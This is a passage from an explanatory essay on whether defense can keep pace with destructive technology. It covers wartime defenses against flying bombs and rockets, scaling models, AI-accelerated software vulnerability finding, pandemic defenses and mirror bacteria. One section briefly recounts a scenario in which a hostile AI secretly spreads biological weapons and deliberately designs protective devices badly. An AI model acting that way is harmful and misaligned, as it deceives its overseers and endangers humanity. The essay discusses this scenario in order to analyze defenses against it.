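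Launching from aircraft also let the Germans go around the guns. On Christmas Eve 1944, about 50 planes released bombs toward Manchester from off an undefended coast. The British detected 30 of the bombs, and all 30 crossed the coast. Only one hit Manchester, but the attack killed 37 people. Hill admitted that he could not put guns everywhere and that further attacks from new directions would have had some success. The Germans were short of fuel and never repeated the attack.

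The defenders also had to hold out only until the beginning of September 1944, when Allied armies captured the launching areas in northern France and ended the main attack.

### The rocket that nobody could shoot down

A week later, on September 8, the first V-2 rocket hit London and killed three people. It fell at several times the speed of sound, so its victims did not hear it coming. According to *The Long-Range Rocket*, a chapter of the same official history, 1,115 rockets came down in or near Britain by the following March. The defenders did not intercept any of the rockets, which killed about 2,700 people and seriously injured 6,500.

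General Pile, who commanded the anti-aircraft guns, proposed firing about 150 shells into the path of each rocket. His staff put the chance of success at one in fifty, while Watson-Watt thought it was one in a thousand. A panel of scientists later suggested that 400 shells might raise the chance to one in thirty, but the military chiefs decided against a trial, fearing its effect on public morale.

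Attacking the launchers was hardly easier. The Germans fired from small slabs let into roads and from woods around The Hague, and could then move on. Repeated attacks on one wood in February 1945 probably caused a two-and-a-half-day lull in firing. In March, bombers aiming at the same wood corrected wrongly for the wind and hit a crowded Dutch neighborhood. Radar did help protect London's underground railway. From January, operators warned staff of incoming rockets so that they could close the floodgates in the tunnels under the Thames. Only eight of the 228 warnings were false.

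Britain had nothing that could hit the V-2, even though its scientists understood the weapon quite well. By August 1944, with the help of a stray rocket that had landed in Sweden and fragments that Polish agents had collected, they knew that it weighed about twelve tons and carried a one-ton warhead.

The V-2's limitation was the effort needed to produce it. In his report's summary of the campaign, printed in The London Gazette (1948), Hill estimated that one rocket took about twenty times the productive effort of a flying bomb. From September 1944 onward, about 5 percent of the flying bombs the Germans launched reached London, so twenty of them would have put about one bomb on the city. One rocket, which took the same effort, could not have done better. Defense had made a hit with a flying bomb take roughly as much effort as a hit with the rocket, which nobody could stop.

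### What the successful defenders had in common

All these defenders survived the first attacks with most of their society intact. Chlorine opened a gap in one part of one front. The flying bombs killed about 3,000 people in five weeks, in a country of nearly 50 million. Surviving the first attacks mattered because the defenders learned much of what they needed while under attack. Nobody knew in advance that the guns should be on the coast, and the gunners needed hundreds of targets before they became good at hitting them.

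Defenders could also see what was attacking them. Chemists could identify a gas, and radar operators could plot the bombs' courses and count how many got through. With this kind of feedback, Hill could tell within weeks whether his decision had worked. Defenders would get much poorer feedback on a weapon that acts invisibly or long after its release, as a pathogen might.

Knowing how to counter a weapon was not enough without factories to produce the defense. Russian troops faced German gas clouds from May 1915, only weeks after Ypres. The Russian chemist Vladimir Ipatieff wrote that the first attack poisoned seven or eight thousand men in a night and that most died, although historians dispute the Russian figures. The principle of the gas mask was already known, but corruption, poor transport and slow production delayed good masks, and heavy losses continued. Britain in 1944, by contrast,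 could draw on both its own industry and America's. Time matters just as much for vaccines, which have to reach people before the disease does, and for software, where a repair helps only those who have installed it.

Finally, the attackers were states with a limited supply of weapons and territory that an army could occupy. Defenders had to reduce the damage until their side won. This strategy doesn't carry over well to the apocalyptic residual, whose members have no launching area to capture.

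### Leakage

In each of these successes, some attacks got through. If a defense stops each attack independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks gets through is 1 − *p*^*n*. A defense that stops 90 percent of attacks has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, chance of letting through at least one of ten.

| Share of attacks stopped | Average number getting through, out of 10 | Chance that at least one of 10 gets through | Chance that at least one of 100 gets through |
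|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 | 99.9 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| 90 percent | 1 | 65 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| 99 percent | 0.1 | 10 percent | 63 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.01 | 1 percent | 10 percent |

For flying bombs, the second column matters most, because stopping more bombs saved lives even when many others got through. In the first five weeks, there were two or three deaths for every bomb that reached London. If the defenders had done no better in the next seven weeks, about 1,640 bombs would have reached the city instead of 1,070. The improvement therefore spared well over a thousand lives, even though more than a quarter of the bombs still arrived.

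If one successful attack is enough to destroy a country, partial interception is worth very little, because the defenders have to stop every attack. Suppose that each of the 7,488 flying bombs the British observed had been able to destroy the country. To have a 90 percent chance of survival, the defenders would have had to miss no more than about one in 71,000. In their best month they missed 27 percent. Missile defense against nuclear weapons falls somewhere between this hypothetical case and the actual flying bombs, since a single warhead destroys a city rather than a country.

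If three layers of defense each stop half of what reaches them, only one attack in eight gets through. But that calculation holds only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons, and an intelligent attacker looks for conditions in which several fail together. London had fighters over the sea, guns on the coast, more fighters inland and then a barrage of balloons. The Germans usually saved their heaviest attacks for bad weather, which hampered both groups of fighters. Manchester's defenses included no coastal guns. A defense that stops 73 percent of attacks in one place may stop almost none in another, so an average interception rate can make a defense seem more reliable than it is.

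### Only survivors write military history

We can't conclude from these episodes that defense usually wins, because if a weapon had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to add it to the list. Anyone alive to study the record would find no such weapon in it, whether the danger had been small or large.

This objection is weaker for devastation in Bostrom's sense, which could leave billions of people alive, some of whom would certainly write about it. The fact that no new weapon has caused such a disaster is therefore real evidence, but not strong evidence, because there have been few important new weapons. Suppose there have been thirty since siege cannon. If each had a 5 percent chance of devastating civilization, there would still have been a 21 percent chance that none of them did.

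The choice of episodes also biases the record toward successful defenses. Gas masks and coastal guns make good stories about ingenuity, and the British, who were on the winning side in 1945, could write the official history. A fair count would include the towns that Charles VIII took before anyone had built a bastion, the peoples of the Americas who were conquered before they could copy European weapons, and nuclear missiles, against which no country has a reliable defense.

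None of the weapons that defenders learned to counter came close to devastating civilization. Germany launched 10,492 flying bombs at Britain. If every one had reached London and killed as many people as the early ones did, they would have killed about 25,000 people, or one in every 2,000 in the country.

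## Does defense gain on attack as technology advances?

A few wartime episodes can't show whether defenders usually catch up, so several writers have looked for a general rule. Some expect defense to win once both sides have invested enough, while Bostrom thinks destruction might keep the advantage forever. Software is a current test case because AI is quickly making both attackers and defenders better at finding its flaws.

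### What happens when both sides spend more

Scholars of war often express the offense-defense balance as a single ratio. If an invader must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that using a single ratio assumes the balance stays the same however much the two sides spend. They argue that it often changes, and that when both sides invest more, this tends to help attackers at first and defenders later.

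One of their examples is a ground invasion. Suppose a border has ten places where an army could attack, and at most 10,000 soldiers per side can usefully fight at each. To break through, the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender at that place. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker fills as many places as it can. The two armies are the same size in every row below.

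| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each place | Places attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | None |

When armies are small, the defender can only cover the border thinly, so a concentrated attack succeeds. As both armies grow, the defender can eventually cover the whole border well, and crowding stops the attacker from concentrating any further. France's Maginot Line, a string of forts on its eastern border, did not cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited this gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

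Defenders eventually gain the advantage only if they can cover every route of attack, which missile defense probably can't do. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, two of ten missiles get through on average, and 20 of 100, so doubling both arsenals doubles the number that get through. To reverse this, the ship would have to launch enough interceptors to block every path, but they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so their model doesn't show that enough spending would eventually defeat a plague.

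Even if defense wins in the long run, people have to survive the period when attackers are gaining. Buterin said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that critics of d/acc often ask what use it would be if dangerous AI were five years away rather than fifty.

States may also fare worst when attackers have a moderate advantage. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense is much stronger, because small armies are enough to deter an attack. When attackers have a moderate advantage, the states pay for large armies, and any wars they fight are large too. A very strong offense makes war likely but tends to make it short and less destructive. With a black-ball technology, though, even an hour-long war could devastate civilization. The model still suggests that a modest shift toward defense could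 make things worse before a larger one made them better.

### Can a strong defense make up for a weak one?

Buterin argues that attackers having the advantage in one area need not be a disaster, because strong defenses in other areas can compensate. He says that cannon defeated castles, but it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. That is hard to accept given nuclear weapons. Strong defenses in one area also may not protect against attacks in another. For example, excellent computer security does nothing to stop a virus from spreading between people.

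A strong defense can compensate for a weak one if an attacker has to get past both, but not if the attacker can choose between them. Suppose three independent defenses each stop 90 percent of attempts. An attacker who must beat all three succeeds on average once in a thousand tries. If beating any one is enough, an attacker who tries each once has a 27 percent chance of success. Good computer security might therefore stop a terrorist who needs to steal a pathogen's design from a laboratory, but it would not stop one who already has it.

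A new defense can make another danger worse. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1*, from The Course Correct, describes an imaginary country that builds impenetrable walls along its borders to keep out an invader. Another neighbor has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons but has never used them, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear. The example is contrived, and The Course Correct concedes that the problem might disappear if travelers still crossed the border. But it shows that "more defense" is too vague a goal, because each pair of opponents has its own offense-defense balance.

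### Could destruction keep the advantage forever?

Bostrom uses "technological maturity" to mean a state in which humanity has come about as close as it ever could to complete control over nature. If destruction still had the advantage over defense at that point, no later invention would reverse it, and lasting safety would require stabilization.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls a recipe for ruin "dominant" if it would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what other technology people had. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be one, though he considers it implausible. He takes self-replicating machines more seriously, because something similar has happened on Earth at least twice, when life began and when early organisms filled the atmosphere with oxygen. He thinks it plausible that somebody could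 easily create such machines and that the only good protection would be to prevent their development. For less extreme recipes, the outcome may depend on the order of invention. For example, a missile shield is more useful if it arrives before many countries have long-range missiles.

Attackers have kept the advantage in ordinary violence for thousands of years. The AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2025) points out in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that societies respond to murder by hunting down murderers, because giving everyone enough body armor wouldn't be feasible. Civilization can live with this weakness because a person with a knife kills only a few people.

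A defense can also be affordable even when it costs far more than the attack. Suppose that a weapon costs $1,000 to make and that protecting all 8.2 billion people against it costs $100 per person per year. The defense then costs $820 billion a year, which is 820 million times the cost of the weapon but less than 1 percent of world output. The world can afford such a ratio against the apocalyptic residual because nearly everyone is on the side of the defense. A high ratio is much harder to afford against a rival state that can also spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and no amount of spending is enough against a weapon for which no adequate protection exists.

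### Should anyone expect a black ball?

Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look random. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Ćirković objects that engineers develop technologies step by step from earlier ones, so researchers could map which inventions lead to which. They could then find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to repairing a car. An owner looking at tens of thousands of parts has no hope of finding the fault, but a good mechanic knows roughly what each group of parts does. Some say technology is too complex to map, and he replies that people have often wrongly declared things impossible. He offers the map as an addition to Bostrom's proposals rather than a refutation.

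But nobody has experience with black balls the way a mechanic has experience with broken cars. An accurate map would also be dangerous to publish, because the apocalyptic residual could use it, just as governments could, to find which line of research leads to an easy bomb. Keeping the map secret would bring back all of Szilard's difficulties.

The urn is also misleading because discoveries are related to one another, unlike the balls in an urn. The chemistry that explains how a gas poisons people also helps explain how a mask could trap it. Knowledge of a danger and its remedy may therefore grow together, though research on remedies can also reveal new dangers. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in a 1955 essay, which Nielsen quotes, that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs".

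Some advocates of faster progress conclude that slowing down would be a mistake because it would also delay defenses. They doubt that governments would steer research well, since most can't get rid of wasteful farm subsidies. Faster research would help somewhat. In the earlier example, a weapon brings a 1 percent risk each month and a defense takes two years. If that wait consists of a year of research and a year of production, doubling the speed of research alone cuts it to 18 months and reduces the total risk from about 21 percent to about 17 percent.

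This argument is weakest on production, because an attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while the protection may have to reach everybody and keep working. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that people build defenses in advance. In a reply to Kokotajlo, he asked why nobody had made an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

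The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is skeptical that technology is bringing the world closer to something like the easy bomb, and he warns of the downsides of relying too heavily on stronger governance. Nielsen expects people to discover recipes for ruin eventually if present institutions continue. He suspects that training explains much of the disagreement, because physicists and chemists have a sense, which economists mostly lack, of how much power is hidden in matter, while economists understand scarcity better. Nielsen admits that he is offering an opinion rather than a detailed argument.

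### Software as a test

Finding flaws in software has become much cheaper. *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* (Chaliasos, 2026) dates the change to late 2025, when AI tools for finding flaws and writing attacks became practical. No single company kept this ability to itself for long. Anthropic at first withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release, but *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found a generally available OpenAI model about as capable. Another company reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

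Garfinkel and Dafoe have a simple model of software attack and defense. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them, and the defender finds and fixes *D*. If the two sides search independently, the attacker can expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. If the program has 100 flaws and both sides have equally good tools, the attacker expects nine usable flaws when each side finds 10, and 25 when each finds 50. The number falls back to nine when each finds 90, and to about one when each finds 99. Better tools therefore help the attacker until each side can find half of the flaws, and after that they help the defender.

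Defenders do better than this if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, and worse if programmers add new flaws faster than anyone can remove the old ones.

Buterin expects developers to get well past the halfway point. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, he argues that AI will help them find flaws before anyone can exploit them, especially when combined with formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Developers have a head start because they can search a program for flaws before they release it. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* also points out that once a flaw is fixed, attackers can never use it again.

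A proof that a program is correct covers only what the proof describes. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer tested a version of the widely used compression program zlib that had been verified in the proof language Lean. Testing it with many automatically generated inputs exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run. Formal verification can still remove whole classes of mistakes, but a developer who wants to find every bug also has to check everything the program depends on.

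Early testing matters most for designs that many other programs will rely on. If researchers break a proposed encryption method before anyone uses it, its designers can withdraw it, but attackers who break one already in use may be able to exploit it for a long time before everyone has switched to another.

Most software is already in use, so its developers have lost their head start. Chaliasos reports a rise in exploits, which are attacks that use a software flaw. The number of exploited flaws can rise even if attackers exploit the same share of recorded flaws. If people record 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit 1.4 percent of each year's flaws, the number exploited doubles from 700 to 1,400. Counts like these also don't measure how much damage each attack did, and they leave out flaws that only attackers know about.

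Defenders still have to repair the flaws they find. Schneier on Security notes that how much they gain from AI depends on how well it can both find and patch software flaws.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the attacker can still use a flaw that the defender has found but not fixed. If each side finds 60 of a program's 100 flaws and the defender fixes all 60 it found, the attacker is left with 24 it can use. If the defender fixes only six, the attacker is left with about 56. Finding flaws faster does little for defenders unless they can also fix them faster.

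Many targets may not manage to defend themselves as technology advances. *The Dual-Use Gap* lists abandoned software packages, small teams and ordinary people with phones among the weak ones. An attacker can try the same method on all of them, but each needs a defense that works in its own circumstances. A large company may become safer while a town council becomes easier to rob.

Software is nevertheless close to the best case for defenders. They can read all of their own code and attack a copy of it millions of times without hurting anyone. Once they have written a fix, copying it costs almost nothing, and it can reach computers around the world within hours. If the design itself is bad, they can replace it. Doctors facing a new virus, by contrast, can't redesign the human body to remove the weakness, and even after they have a vaccine, somebody has to manufacture and deliver billions of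 doses.

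## Could defenses make an engineered pandemic survivable?

Defenses could probably stop an engineered airborne disease that spreads between people, if most of the equipment were in place beforehand and people were willing to use it. They would do much less against an organism that also lived in soil and plants. A pathogen able to kill billions is the closest real equivalent of the easily made bomb, which makes it the hardest test of d/acc. The biologist Kevin Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that he sees few plausible futures in which people never learn to build agents that could bring down today's civilization. But unlike a bomb, a contagious disease has to spread from person to person, and defenders can interfere at each step.

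### Why an outbreak dies out

A disease's reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If *R* is 2, ten cases lead to 20, then 40, then 80. If *R* is 0.5, ten cases lead to five, then two or three, and soon to none. When *R* is below 1, an outbreak infects about 1/(1 − *R*) people in total for each person infected at the start.

When *R* is above 1, the disease spreads until too few uninfected people remain to keep it going. In the simplest model, where everyone mixes at random and nobody becomes more careful, the share *z* of people eventually infected satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*).

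| *R* | Share eventually infected | Share who die if the disease kills half its victims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | About six people per initial case | Close to zero |
| 1.2 | 31 percent | 16 percent |
| 1.5 | 58 percent | 29 percent |
| 2 | 80 percent | 40 percent |
| 4.2 | 98 percent | 49 percent |

Defenders can therefore save billions of lives without getting *R* below 1. Against a disease this deadly, an *R* slightly under 1.2 would keep deaths below Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent.

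### Buterin's three factors

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin estimates how much several defenses together could reduce the transmission of airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut it by a factor of four, tests that immediately told people they were infected, so they could quarantine, by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the airways' immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. If the three work independently, their effects multiply to 18. Buterin puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20 and thinks that would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

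Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles would infect 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. Buterin's factors reduce an *R* of 15 to 15/18, or 0.83. This leaves little room for error, as the table shows.

| Case | Cleaner air | Quarantine | Immune boost | Total | *R*, starting from 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's figures | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 18 | 0.83 |
| No immune boost | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 1.25 |
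| No quarantine | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Weaker adoption of all three | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

With weaker adoption, nearly everyone would still catch a disease as contagious as measles, but measles is an extreme case. If a disease started with an *R* of 3, roughly that of the first strain of Covid, even weaker adoption would reduce its *R* to 0.83.

Buterin offers his factors as illustrations, and some are better supported than others. The immune boost is the most speculative, and without it the combined defenses fail against measles.

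### Cleaner air

Filters can plausibly cut the concentration of airborne germs in a single room to about a quarter. This would happen if fresh air replaced the room's air twice an hour and the filters cleaned as much air as six more replacements an hour would. Filtering does little to protect someone standing directly in front of a person who is coughing.

Ultraviolet lamps can also clean the air. During a measles epidemic in 1941, William Wells compared Philadelphia-area classrooms with and without lamps that disinfected the air near the ceiling. About 13 percent of susceptible children caught measles in the classrooms with lamps, compared with about 54 percent in those without. Later trials found much less benefit where the children also mixed elsewhere, such as on school buses, so cleaner air has to cover most of the places where people meet.

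Newer lamps use far-ultraviolet light, which barely penetrates the skin, so they can shine directly into occupied rooms. In a room-sized chamber in Leeds, such lamps removed 98 percent of airborne bacteria within minutes, but a chamber test can't measure how many infections they would prevent in a city. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity program at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wants more studies of the lamps. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he doubts they could be everywhere within two years.

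As a stopgap, Snyder-Beattie suggests glycol vapor, the chemical in theatrical fog, which dries out microbes and damages their membranes. Studies in the 1940s found that it cut airborne germs by a factor of about 10,000. He expects a factor of about 30 in a real building, because air keeps moving in and out. The United States already makes enough glycol to treat its industrial floor space and many homes around the clock. He would like more research on the effects of breathing it for long periods.

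Few buildings have to meet any standard for controlling airborne infection. ASHRAE, the American society that writes ventilation standards, published its first standard for airborne infection in 2023, but buildings don't have to follow it unless a government adopts it.

### Tests and quarantine

If a share *c* of infected people quarantine, and each prevents a share *s* of the infections they would have caused, transmission falls by a factor of 1/(1 − *cs*). To reach Buterin's factor of three, *cs* has to be two thirds, for example if 80 percent of infected people quarantine and each prevents 83 percent of the infections. If only half quarantine and each prevents two thirds, the factor is 1.5.

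The people most likely to spread a disease may not know that they have it, so tests have to detect it before they feel ill. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which pocket devices detect the new virus in a single breath or in the air of a room. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay home if they test positive, and the pandemic disappears within two months. Even perfect quarantine by 60 percent of people would cut transmission only by a factor of 2.5, so in his story filtered air has already prevented much of the spread.

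### Respirators

Masks, which are not among Buterin's three factors, could make up for weak adoption of the other defenses. Snyder-Beattie favors elastomeric respirators, which are reusable silicone masks with replaceable filters that remove about 99 percent of particles. A model without an exhalation valve also filters the wearer's breath. If two people wear this model, transmission between them falls by a factor of 10,000 (100 × 100).

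The benefit depends heavily on how many people wear them. If a share *a* of people do and everyone mixes at random, transmission falls to (1 − 0.99*a*)² of its original level.

| Share of people wearing respirators | Reduction in transmission | *R*, starting from 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1.8 times | 8.5 |
| 50 percent | 3.9 times | 3.8 |
| 75 percent | 15 times | 0.99 |
| 90 percent | 84 times | 0.18 |

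An almost perfect respirator worn by only half of people does about as well as Buterin's cleaner air. If 52 percent of people wore one in addition to the weaker version of his stack, which leaves *R* at 4.2, that would be enough to stop the disease.

This assumes that people take their masks off at random times, but families take them off together at dinner. If a tenth of transmission would normally happen at such times, *R* for a measles-like disease can't fall below 1.5, however good the masks are. Homes would still need clean air or quick tests.

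Real campaigns have fallen well short of these numbers. In a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages during the Covid pandemic, Jason Abaluck and colleagues raised proper mask-wearing from 13 to 42 percent, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9 percent. The trial used cloth and surgical masks, which leak much more than respirators.

The respirators cost about $50 each, but Snyder-Beattie is fairly confident that mass production could cut this to $10. At that price, one for each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost $82 billion. The respirators keep for about 20 years, so the annual cost would be about $4 billion. Covering only the United States would cost about $170 million a year, compared with the roughly $10 billion he says the country spends annually on missile defense.

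Governments have mostly not bought reusable masks. When Covid arrived, the American national stockpile did not hold enough disposable masks even for essential workers. In 2025, Snyder-Beattie knew of only one large order for reusable masks, from the US Department of Defense. He was helping to set up a nonprofit that might stockpile them for essential workers, and estimated that 30 million would cost at most $300 million.

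### Finding a new disease in time

Most tests are designed to detect a known disease. To find an unknown one, laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in wastewater, or in swabs from healthy people, and search for anything unusual. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy funds, was doing this at more than 20 American wastewater sites in 2025 and had also tried swabbing passengers on the Boston subway. It expected that by the end of that year it could detect a new virus before 1 percent of a population had been infected. In the United States, more than three million people could still be infected by then.

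Detecting it at 0.1 percent would take roughly ten times as much sequencing. If infections double every three days, the extra sequencing provides the warning about ten days earlier. If they double every month, the warning comes more than three months earlier. Sequencing is most useful against a slow disease with no early symptoms, which doctors might otherwise miss for years. HIV spread for decades before anyone discovered it. For a fast disease that makes people visibly ill, Snyder-Beattie expects hospitals to raise the alarm sooner. Chinese scientists sequenced the Covid virus within two weeks of the first known cluster of cases.

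### Vaccines

Scientists can now design a vaccine in a day, according to an interview in Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, but they can't run a human trial against a virus that has never infected anyone. The first Covid vaccines took almost a year. Public health groups hope to cut this to 100 days, but that may still be too slow. According to Snyder-Beattie, the omicron variant infected about 80 percent of China's population in six weeks.

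The other defenses matter partly because they slow the spread while a vaccine is being developed. If infections double every three days, 100 days allows 33 doublings, enough for one case to become eight billion. If masks and filters lengthen the doubling time to ten days, one case becomes about 1,000 over the same period.

A vaccine also may not work. After 40 years of research there is still no vaccine against HIV, and bacteria are generally harder to vaccinate against than viruses. In an Australian experiment, an altered mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. Snyder-Beattie does not think anyone can have a medicine ready for every disease an attacker might choose. He is more hopeful about the long run, because anything that reproduces has delicate parts that some molecule could disrupt.

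### What an attacker could change

Releasing a disease in many cities at once matters little if *R* is already below 1. If an attacker infects 1,000 people in each of 12 cities and *R* is 0.83, about 72,000 people will be infected in total, which would be terrible but far from devastation. If *R* is still above 1, the extra releases mainly leave defenders less time. When infections double every three days, starting with 12 times as many cases brings the peak forward by about 11 days. If the attacker releases several different diseases, filters and respirators work against all of them, but each disease may need its own vaccine.

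Filters don't stop a disease that spreads through water, insects or touch. Disinfectant can decontaminate surfaces, and the United States produces enough ethanol to wipe down every major household surface daily. Skin is a good barrier, and Snyder-Beattie considers the lungs by far the weakest point, so he puts respirators first.

Public refusal may be the more serious problem. Buterin argues in *d/acc* that compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates during Covid caused a political backlash that could last for decades. He prefers protection that works without anyone's cooperation, such as filtered air. Snyder-Beattie thinks people would cooperate much more if the disease were deadlier, as they did with SARS, which was about ten times as deadly as Covid and which several countries contained. That is plausible once people start dying, but if a disease caused no symptoms for months, people would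 have to wear respirators because of a laboratory result while everyone around them still seemed healthy.

### Could defenders deploy all this quickly enough?

Buterin's essay answers *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others. In one of its endings, a hostile AI secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and then triggers them. Buterin replies that if the strongest AI could cover the prairies with factories by then, the second strongest could install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He also thinks a good chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

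Kokotajlo agrees that such countermeasures could defeat a biological attack if a rival company with a trustworthy AI deployed them, but he doubts that such a rival would exist. He expects the leading companies to merge or drive out their competitors, and he fears that defenders couldn't overcome even a six-month lead. If the only very capable AIs were hostile, they would also design the protective devices and could secretly design them badly. He would be more optimistic if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he thinks the extra work of making an AI trustworthy would probably delay a company by more than that.

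In the same discussion, Tom Davidson answered that a six-month delay seems tolerable because building physical infrastructure takes years anyway. But the delay may hurt defenders more. Snyder-Beattie points out that AI speeds up design more than manufacturing, so a weaker AI might produce biological weapons before a stronger one could produce enough masks.

Kokotajlo's objection applies mainly to defenses that people put off until a crisis. A respirator already in a cupboard works regardless of which company is ahead, although a hostile AI with enough political influence might persuade people not to use it. Kokotajlo accepts that longer timelines would leave more room for defense.

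### Mirror bacteria

Buterin concedes that his biological arguments do not cover mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it might be possible in 10 to 30 years.

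In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. Some of the 38 scientists had hoped to create them, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They worry that immune systems, which recognize invaders largely by molecular shape, might miss mirror bacteria. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally lets immune cells display pieces of an invader, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria that got in this way might keep growing.

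Animals and plants probably have the same weakness. Many of the viruses and microscopic predators that limit ordinary bacteria would also be unable to infect or digest mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues, who stress that their analysis is uncertain, could not rule out fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic above 10 percent but probably not above 80 percent.

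*R* is little help here, because people would catch the bacteria from soil, trees and dust. Each person would need constant protection even if nobody ever infected anyone else. Nobody knows how common the bacteria would become, but suppose, as an invented example, that an unprotected person would breathe in a fatal infection about once every ten days. Someone who always wore a respirator that removed 99 percent of the bacteria would have a 69 percent chance of surviving a year. If they took it off for one hour a day in unfiltered air, the chance would fall to 15 percent. If their combined protection cut exposure by a factor of 10,000 at all times, it would be 99.6 percent.

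### Living with them

Snyder-Beattie thinks masks and protected buildings could still save most people, at least in the United States. A fan would blow air into a house through a fine filter, keeping the pressure slightly higher inside so air would leak out through the cracks instead of in. Laboratories already keep mice without working immune systems alive in rooms that rely on filters and careful handling. About 60 percent of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through such a filter, and people might improvise the filters from fiberglass insulation. He admits that the plan is only theoretical, and in 2025 he was looking for even one person to test it full-time.

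Medicine would offer little relief, because people might have to take antibiotics every day for life and total US antibiotic production would cover only about a tenth of the population. If the crops died, factories could grow edible bacteria on natural gas. Snyder-Beattie's team calculated that the United States could feed its whole population this way with about 15 percent of its gas production, after an investment of roughly $500 billion. Many poorer countries have less gas and much less stored food.

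Adamala and colleagues judge that countermeasures against mirror life could prevent only a fraction of the harm, because nobody could deploy them across the world's ecosystems. Snyder-Beattie's plan is consistent with this judgment, since it protects people rather than ecosystems. Buterin says it is easier to see how to defend against mirror life because it could not defeat humanity suddenly, but this looks too optimistic. If billions of people had to live behind filters while farms failed, world output could easily stay below half its old level for a decade. That would meet Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation, even if humanity survived.

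### Agreeing not to build them

The main defense against mirror bacteria is therefore not to create them, and this effort has started well. Adamala and colleagues recommended banning both research that aims to create them and the production of a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two contributors to the Adamala paper wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all work toward mirror bacteria had stopped. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) also reports no known projects, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded some, a few as recently as 2019.

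This is a rare case of scientists recognizing a possibly civilization-destroying technology at least a decade before anyone could build it. It helped that giving up mirror bacteria meant losing very little. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria, and participants at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) saw few risks in the molecules themselves.

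The harder question is how close researchers should be allowed to get to creating a living mirror cell. Snyder-Beattie thinks the scientists' agreement has cut the risk by a factor of two to four, but he worries that legitimate research could stop just short of creating one and leave only a small step for somebody else. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, also warns that progress could enable a wider range of people to attempt it, and proposes a global forum to set red lines. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

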